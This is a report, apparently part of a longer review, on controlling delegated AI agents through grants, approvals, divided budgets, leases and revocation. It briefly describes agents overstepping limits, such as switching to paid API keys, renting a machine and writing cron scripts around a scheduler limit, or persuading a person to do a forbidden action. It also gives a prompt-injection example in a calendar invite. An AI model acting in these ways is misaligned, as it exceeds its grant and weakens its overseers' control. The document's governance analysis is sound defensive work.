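| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched in February |
| OpenID Foundation | Tokens for agents acting on a person's behalf | Proposal |

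AIMS covers more of the problem than any other document in the review. It addresses how agents identify themselves, how information about the user survives delegation, and what records to keep. But in April important parts of its security guidance were still unwritten, and it doesn't specify how to block an unauthorized action.

NIST's concept paper identifies weaknesses in audit records and calls for logs that agents can't alter. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, wants tokens to distinguish an agent from the person it works for. Its proposal relies on asking the person for consent through a separate channel, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with agents that act without supervision. Agents that create more agents would make the problem worse, since one request from a person could lead to hundreds of consent requests.

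The most practical recent change came from outside these bodies, in the July 28 revision of MCP. It lets an agent start with a small set of permissions and request more when an operation needs them, and it requires the agent to specify which service a token is for. These rules cover the connection between an agent and a tool, but not the chain of agents that led to the request.

### Intent

If the outage warning on Wednesday had been a false alarm, or the job had posted a customer's address to the alerts channel, the request would still have passed every check. Surapani and colleagues accept that a signature can prove only that the holder of a key authorized something. It can't prove that Ines understood and intended the particular action, because a model worked out the steps between her request and the message. They conclude that more cryptography won't solve this problem.

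Their main answer is to ask the person before actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The question has to be specific. Ines learns very little from "Allow this action?", so a useful prompt would show the operation, the recipient, the data involved and whatever had influenced the request. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that also ties the approval to an exact description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches that description.

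Services can also consider where the idea for an action came from. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant proposes looking up the salary and then emailing it. An independent control refuses both steps because the user granted access only to the calendar and the idea came from untrusted text. The control doesn't need to recognize the sentence as an attack. The user sees what happened and can confirm the refusal or allow the action once.

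The control has to be in the right place to do this. The email service would receive a valid token and an outside recipient, but not the invitation. A control inside the agent's framework could check the invitation, but an agent with a shell might send the email by another route. A company would therefore need controls in both places, and it would still have to accept some mistakes within the permissions it gave. Asking people to approve every action wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because they start approving constant prompts without reading them.

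### Vague instructions

A chain offers little protection if the first grant allows almost anything. People tend to give agents goals, such as "triage these tickets", and somebody has to turn each goal into a list of permissions. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and the resulting grant allows spending up to $1,500. The agent finds a fare of $847, but the grant would also allow it to pay $1,400, which isn't what the user asked for.

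One system in the review has a model write narrower permissions from the user's request. But the model then helps decide its own permissions, and somebody who manipulates its instructions could get it to write a broader grant. To address this, Surapani and colleagues suggest that the system show the proposed permissions in plain language for the user to approve or narrow, or that an organization prepare standard grants for common tasks.

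Standard grants seem well suited to scheduled jobs, because many of them do similar things. A company could define "monitor a service" as permission to read one status page and post to one channel for 30 days. Ines's agent could use that grant instead of writing its own, but would have to ask before renting a machine. Unusual tasks wouldn't fit a standard grant, so somebody would still need to read their proposed permissions carefully.

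Instructions can also become vaguer as agents pass them down the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that agents may pass on any request that doesn't break an obvious rule, so small misunderstandings spread from one agent to the next. It says agents should question ambiguous requests or ask a human to confirm them. Attenuation limits the damage from a misunderstanding but doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

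### Copied keys

dev112's scripts used a paid key from a settings file, and OpenAI's server accepted it without any record of who had approved the spending. A chain of signed grants would have made no difference while that key still worked. This is a serious objection because the practice is common. Besides the organizations that run agents on shared keys, others let agents use a person's own credentials. Only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own, according to a figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

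The remedy is to stop giving agents keys they can copy. An intermediary can hold the key and make each call for the agent after checking the agent's grant, as some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey do. Ines's scripts would then contain no key that worked elsewhere. A service can also issue tokens that work only with a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself, though a script that copied both would still gain access.

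Dalugoda argues that a missing chain is useful evidence, since an action without one points to an unrecorded delegation. It is useful only if somebody checks for it, and a service that still accepts plain keys has no reason to. The services would also have to pay for much of the change, while their customers got most of the benefit. Surapani and colleagues compare this to the slow adoption of email authentication, and recommend making registered credentials easier to get than copied ones. Otherwise, developers will keep pasting keys into scripts, because that takes a few seconds.

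### Who answers for the result

Naming a person in every chain also reduces that person's privacy. Outside companies can learn who works on what, and a log of grants could show much of what the person did each day. The IETF allows tokens to identify a user by a pseudonym alone. The messaging service might then see an employee number that only Ines's employer could match to her. A Human Delegation Provenance token can't be verified if her identity is removed after she issues it, so the token has to contain the pseudonym from the start. Surapani and colleagues also describe cryptographic methods for proving that an authorized person approved an action without revealing who that person was. These methods exist for single credentials, but there is no standard way to combine them across a whole chain.

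A pseudonym doesn't protect Ines from her employer, which might blame her for whatever the chain led to. She approved a check on the checkout and may never have noticed the rented machine. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn against making a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who has little control over the outcome and is there to absorb the blame. They doubt that a user can reasonably be expected to audit agents many steps down the chain.

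Their proposal is to put "liability firebreaks" into the contracts between the parties. When a chain reaches one, the agent has two options:

- It can accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user.
- It can stop and ask the human for a new grant of authority.

In the framework, liability otherwise passes up the chain one contract at a time. If a subcontractor's agent causes a loss, the customer claims against the agent it hired, and that agent claims against the subcontractor.

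An agent can't pay damages because it has no legal standing, so the vendor, the operator or Ines's employer would have to accept the liability. As of April, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so contracts would have to assign most of the liability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegation system may need firebreaks, but nobody appears to have tested them.

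The second option could also undo the protection. A vendor that wants to avoid liability could have its agents stop and ask at every firebreak. Ines would approve request after request, and each approval would make her look more responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues recognize the danger of too many prompts and would reserve them for uncertain or consequential steps. It would be sensible for an agent to ask Ines before renting a machine with no end date. She could approve a fixed budget, and her employer could agree in advance to bear any cost beyond it that she could not have foreseen.

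## Limiting, expiring and stopping what agents create

A signed grant can keep Ines's script from posting where it has no permission. It doesn't limit how many scripts her agent may create or how much they may spend in total, and a grant with a distant expiry date can let a job run long after anybody wants it. Other controls have to set these limits, starting with whether the agent may create the job at all.

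### Forbidding, asking and quotas

A ban is the easiest rule to state, but it prevents the parallel work that vendors added nesting to support, and an agent may get the same result in a way the ban doesn't cover. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that emails a person and talks them into taking the forbidden action. An agent with a shell can get around a ban without anyone's help. To ban scheduled jobs on Ines's laptop, her company would have to block crontab, the laptop's other schedulers, and any script that waits a minute and repeats.

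The company could instead have the agent ask for approval first. Shavit and colleagues describe human approval as a standard safeguard for actions where even rare failures would be serious, such as a large, irreversible payment. But the user needs enough context to understand each request, and people give each request less thought when they have many to answer. If every agent starts five subagents over three levels, the main agent has 155 descendants. At 30 seconds each, Ines would spend 78 minutes approving them.

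The white paper leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming a "rubber stamp". It mentions minimum review times as one possible practice, but reports no test of them and no figure for how many requests a person can judge properly. Approval fatigue is a reasonable worry, but a company setting a limit on prompts would be guessing at the right number. Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing the number of prompts by grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. Ines could then approve "an hourly check that reads the status page and posts to the alerts channel for 30 days" once, instead of before each run.

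Nobody has to attend to a quota until the agent reaches it, but it may then interrupt legitimate work, which is why Anthropic dropped its cap of 200 subagents. Most of [the caps now shipped](#) limit the number of agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings, mostly on what agents do: the depth of delegation, the total damage their actions could cause, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combining of separate domains, and the computing cost. The infrastructure sets these ceilings when the session starts and keeps the count itself, and the ceilings can only fall as one agent delegates to another. Limiting what agents do seems to fit the problem better than counting them, since twenty subagents reading logs cause less trouble than one forgotten machine. But somebody has to score each action, and Zhou and Zhang note that the design's safety result assumes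 the system admits actions one at a time.

A company can combine quotas, approvals and bans. For example, it could allow a limited number of subagents that end with the session, require one approval for anything that outlasts the session, and ban the few things it never wants agents to create. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends that security teams record such decisions in a table with one row per workflow, including who is responsible for the workflow and when its permission expires.

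### Dividing a budget

Suppose Ines sets a $100 limit and the framework copies that setting to every subagent. With five subagents per agent over three levels, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. Together they can spend $15,600 without any agent exceeding its limit.

The alternative is to take each child's budget out of its parent's. The table shows one way to divide the same $100.

| Level | Agents | Each may spend, if copied | Level total, if copied | Each may spend, if divided | Level total, if divided |
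|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1 | $100 | $100 | $25 | $25 |
| Children | 5 | $100 | $500 | $5 | $25 |
| Grandchildren | 25 | $100 | $2,500 | $1 | $25 |
| Great-grandchildren | 125 | $100 | $12,500 | $0.20 | $25 |
| Whole tree | 156 | | $15,600 | | $100 |

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that division works for a tree of any shape, provided every agent obeys one rule:

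own spending + budgets given to children ≤ own budget

An agent without children can't exceed its budget. A parent and its childless children together can therefore use at most what the parent uses itself plus the children's budgets, and the rule keeps that total within the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the main agent.

Dividing a budget among agents can waste money, because one great-grandchild may run out after 20 cents while another finishes without spending anything. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, a parent lends part of its budget to a child and gets the loan back when the child retires. The system blocks any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget.

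Programmers can get even simple budget arithmetic wrong. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for coordinating agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could give a child −$50 and end up with $150. The programs that ran the agents also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

Signed grants alone don't keep agents within a shared budget. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, a grant can state that the recipient may spend up to 50 cents. The verifier checks that statement but doesn't add up what the recipient has already spent. The protocol leaves total spending to the program that runs the agents. If a user wants one item, two agents could each hold a valid grant to buy it and end up buying two.

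### Budgets under concurrency and failure

Agents can also share one budget without dividing it in advance, but they must not check the balance at the same time. If $10 remains and two subagents both check before either spends, each will treat the full $10 as available. Khan (2026) deliberately provoked this fault in *Token Budgets*. An uncoordinated shared counter overspent in 30 of 30 runs, while three coordinated versions never overspent. One was an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money.

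Khan's own version uses the programming language Rust, where code that spends a budget after giving it away doesn't compile, so a programmer can't forget the lock. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. The biggest single loss was about $2,150. The collection shows that overruns recur in independently written software, but not how common they are, because Khan searched for projects and issues that mentioned them.

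The program has to estimate a call's price to refuse it before it costs anything. Khan's default estimates reserve four to six times the actual cost, so the program can refuse calls that the budget would have covered. The estimates also fail for models with billed hidden reasoning, because the limit on visible output doesn't cover that reasoning. For those models, Khan recommends using the vendor's own controls first.

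A lost reply can break even a correctly divided budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with permission for two payments:

1. The coordinator gives workers A and B one payment each.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
4. The coordinator assumes that A has died and takes A's payment back.
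5. B receives the refunded payment and makes it.
6. A's original payment goes through.

Three payments have now gone out with permission for only two, because the coordinator treated a timeout as proof that nothing had happened. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the money stays reserved until the payment service confirms the outcome or somebody permanently writes off the amount. This can tie up money for a long time, but it keeps the total within the limit. Zhu and Wang proved that the limit holds under stated assumptions and tested the protocol with simulated crashes and lost messages, but not with a real payment provider.

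### Where to put the limit

The framework can't enforce a budget on scripts that call a vendor directly, as dev112's did, but the vendor receives every call made with the key. Khan therefore prefers a cap on the vendor's servers where one fits, since the customer's code can't bypass it. The cap has to cut off spending, though, which [dev112's $600 limit](#) did not do.

Provider caps are also coarse. According to Khan, Amazon's Bedrock can cut off service when a session reaches its budget, but it can't set a separate limit for each agent in the session or cap spending across several providers. A company could put a hard cap on each key and divide the budget among agents inside the framework. The hard cap would still apply to an agent that left the framework, as long as the agent could reach only capped keys.

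### Leases, renewal and new owners

A job can stay within its budget and still keep running after nobody needs it. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, a blog post, describes a user who asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a software integration. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has dropped the integration. The job still runs every week, using a key replaced in April and posting to a Slack channel archived in May. It has been failing unnoticed because nobody reads the error logs.

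Asking for an end date at the start would help a little. But people who want a weekly reminder expect to keep wanting it, and according to the post, most would probably say to leave it running. A lease doesn't depend on people predicting how long they'll want the job, because it ends the job on a set date unless somebody renews it. The table compares three ways to handle the Tuesday job.

| | What happens | Main cost |
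|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The job ends after 90 days, or about 13 runs | It ends even if people still need it |
| Renewal by the owner | The scheduler asks the requester every 90 days and ends the job if there is no answer | More prompts, and the requester may no longer know the answer |
| Transfer of ownership | When the requester changes teams, a former teammate takes over the job or ends it | Somebody has to accept it, and it needs new credentials |

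Automatic expiry suits a job whose absence somebody will notice. It is dangerous for a monitor like Ines's, because a lack of alerts could then mean either that the checkout works or that the monitor has expired. The scheduler should at least warn her team before the lease ends.

Renewal brings back the problem of approval fatigue. An employee with 30 jobs on 30-day leases would get an average of one renewal request a day, and would soon approve them without looking. With 90-day leases, the employee would get one every three days. The agent also mustn't be able to renew leases on its own, as it can with Claude Code's session tasks.

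Transfer works best when somebody changes teams, because the old team knows whether it still needs the job, but it also takes the most work. Anthropic ties a cloud task to one person's account, so a successor would probably have to recreate it under their own. A company could combine the three by offering an employee's jobs to a teammate whenever the employee moves, asking for renewal in other cases, and pausing any job if nobody responds. It could later delete paused jobs that nobody has missed.

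Cron has no leases, and Ines's agent could add a crontab line without using a scheduler that has them. But her company can put the expiry date in the credential. If the credential lasted 30 days, the script would still start every minute after that, but the messaging service would reject its posts. This also works for jobs that nobody has listed. In the earlier example, where agents leave behind five unlisted jobs a day and about 1,000 are running, only about 150 could still act on outside services if their credentials lasted 30 days and nobody renewed them. Expiring credentials wouldn't stop the bill for the rented machine, because the machine keeps running without a token.

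Nobody appears to have compared leases, renewal and transfer in a working company. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes them, but give no evidence on how long the interval should be.

### When the task changes

A job can also exceed its permission before the lease runs out. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (November 2026) considers agents that keep a legitimate goal but find workarounds that go beyond the authority they received for it. Soto proposes requiring fresh authorization whenever a task changes materially. The surrounding system decides whether to allow the new action, because an agent trying to finish its task is badly placed to judge.

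dev112's session is a good example, since its goal never changed when it moved from the subscription to paid calls. Ines's agent made a similar change when it rented a machine.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a material change. If every new command counted, Ines would again have to approve everything. A company could count changes that a program can detect without understanding the task: a new credential, a new recipient, the first payment, or anything that will continue after the session. The check also has to be placed where the agent can't avoid it, unlike the prompt that dev112's scripts never reached.

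### Stopping an agent that two people share

OpenClaw's approach would stop the agent and everything below it when Ines withdraws her permission. That is right for a tree, where each agent has one parent. But suppose Ines and her colleague Marek both use the same log-reading agent, which has started a subagent to write reports. Stopping both agents when Ines withdraws her permission would also stop Marek's work.

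Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose withdrawing a single link instead of a whole branch. Their system treats each delegation as a link in a graph that starts from the humans, and follows the links before and after the withdrawal:

agents to stop = agents reachable before − agents still reachable after

Removing the link from Ines to the log reader leaves Marek's link in place, so both agents are still reachable and keep running. If Marek had never used the log reader, both would stop.

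The researchers tested this on recorded runs of agent workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid parent, VERA kept the agent running, while stopping the whole branch would have ended it. This outcome follows almost directly from the definitions, and the 320 cases probably represent about 16 distinct situations, since each workflow ran 20 times with the same result. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained a shared agent, although the researchers chose the workflows themselves.

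In another test, a stop command that reached only the agents in one organization's own system missed agents in all 880 withdrawals whose effects should have extended to another organization.

When people withdraw at the same time, the system must remove all their links before checking which agents to stop. If Ines and Marek both withdraw and the system checks each link separately, it finds that the log reader still has the other link and leaves it running. In random graphs, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

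VERA's rule assumes that either person's permission is enough. The rule fails if Ines withdraws hers because the log reader has picked up a planted instruction. Marek's permission would keep a contaminated agent running, so her company would need to stop the agent itself. Even if Ines withdraws for an ordinary reason, somebody has to make sure the surviving agent drops her task rather than continuing it on Marek's authority.

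### Children that are offline, and actions half done

Liu, Yu and Jiang define which agents should stop but leave out how the news reaches them. An agent may be on a laptop that is asleep, or cut off from the server that sends the stop command while it can still reach Slack. They suggest planning for the actions it could take in the meantime:

late actions = actions per hour × (hours the credential lasts + hours the news takes to arrive)

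Suppose Ines's script posts once a minute using a credential that lasts an hour. If the order to stop takes five minutes to reach the system that renews the credential, the script could post 65 more times. With a 24-hour credential, it could post 1,445 more times. A short-lived credential therefore limits the script even when a stop command doesn't reach it. Dividing the budget among agents also helps. Zhu and Wang show that an agent that is cut off can spend only what it has already received.

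No command can undo everything an agent has started. Zhou and Zhang explain that revocation can block future reads, but once an agent has submitted a request, only the service handling that request can cancel it. Nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If the outcome of a request is unknown, the system should keep a record of the request, because repeating it could mean buying the same thing twice.

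Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when somebody shuts it down. They suggest that the agent prepare for this by starting a script that will notify the two invitees if the agent stops. This would help the invitees, but the script is itself an automation that outlasts the agent, so it needs its own end date.

### What operating systems and Kubernetes do

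Unix has long been able to stop related programs together. A shell normally puts the programs started by one command into a process group, and a single signal to the group reaches all of them. A program can leave the group by starting its own session, as many background services do. Linux later added control groups, which are harder to leave because new processes stay in their parent's group unless something with sufficient privileges moves them. If Ines's company ran her agent in a control group, it could end the agent's local processes in one step. That would not stop anything cron started later, which would belong to cron's group, or anything running on the rented machine.

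Kubernetes instead lets each object record its owner. When somebody deletes the owner, Kubernetes normally deletes the objects that depend on it. An object with two owners survives until both are gone. Kubernetes is older than VERA but follows the same rule. The administrator can also choose to leave the dependent objects in place, so any orphans are deliberate.

An agent framework could label every job, script and rented machine with the task it belongs to, and a separate program could remove anything whose task has ended. Engineers already run large systems this way, so the approach is well tested for ordinary software. But it depends on every object having the right label, and an agent with a shell and a cloud account can create things without one. To prevent this for rented machines, the cloud provider would have to refuse to rent any without a label.

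### Training models to accept shutdown

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models and opened it to public consultation. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects the draft to growing industry concern about controlling future AI. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

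Ines's scripts would keep running even if the model accepted shutdown. The rule against workarounds might help more. Her agent wrote the scripts because Anthropic's scheduler limits jobs to one run an hour. Whether that was a workaround or a sensible use of another tool depends on why the limit exists, and the agent may have had no way to find out.

### The price of supervision

People delegate to agents so that they can do something else, and every check uses some of the time this saves. An agent that stops at two in the morning to ask a sleeping user about a subagent also loses the rest of the night's work. Shavit and colleagues accept that time-outs and restrictions make agents less useful, and say developers have to weigh this against the risk. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, asks what is left of the promise of autonomous agents if they need constant supervision.

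But the study that Moore summarizes also shows why people supervise agents. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Microsoft found 6,623 reported failures in Reddit posts and surveyed 73 experienced users. They mainly concluded that an agent can complete a task and still violate the user's expectations about how to do it. Posts about failures can't show how often agents fail, but the conclusion fits Ines's case, since her agent did exactly what she asked and left a machine running.

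The objection is strongest against approvals, which take her time whether or not anything is wrong. A divided budget or an expiring credential takes almost none of her time while the work stays within bounds. Her company could let the agent start subagents all night on a fixed budget and block only the machine rental until morning. By then the hourly check would already be running, and the shop would have gone a few hours without a test from outside the company network.
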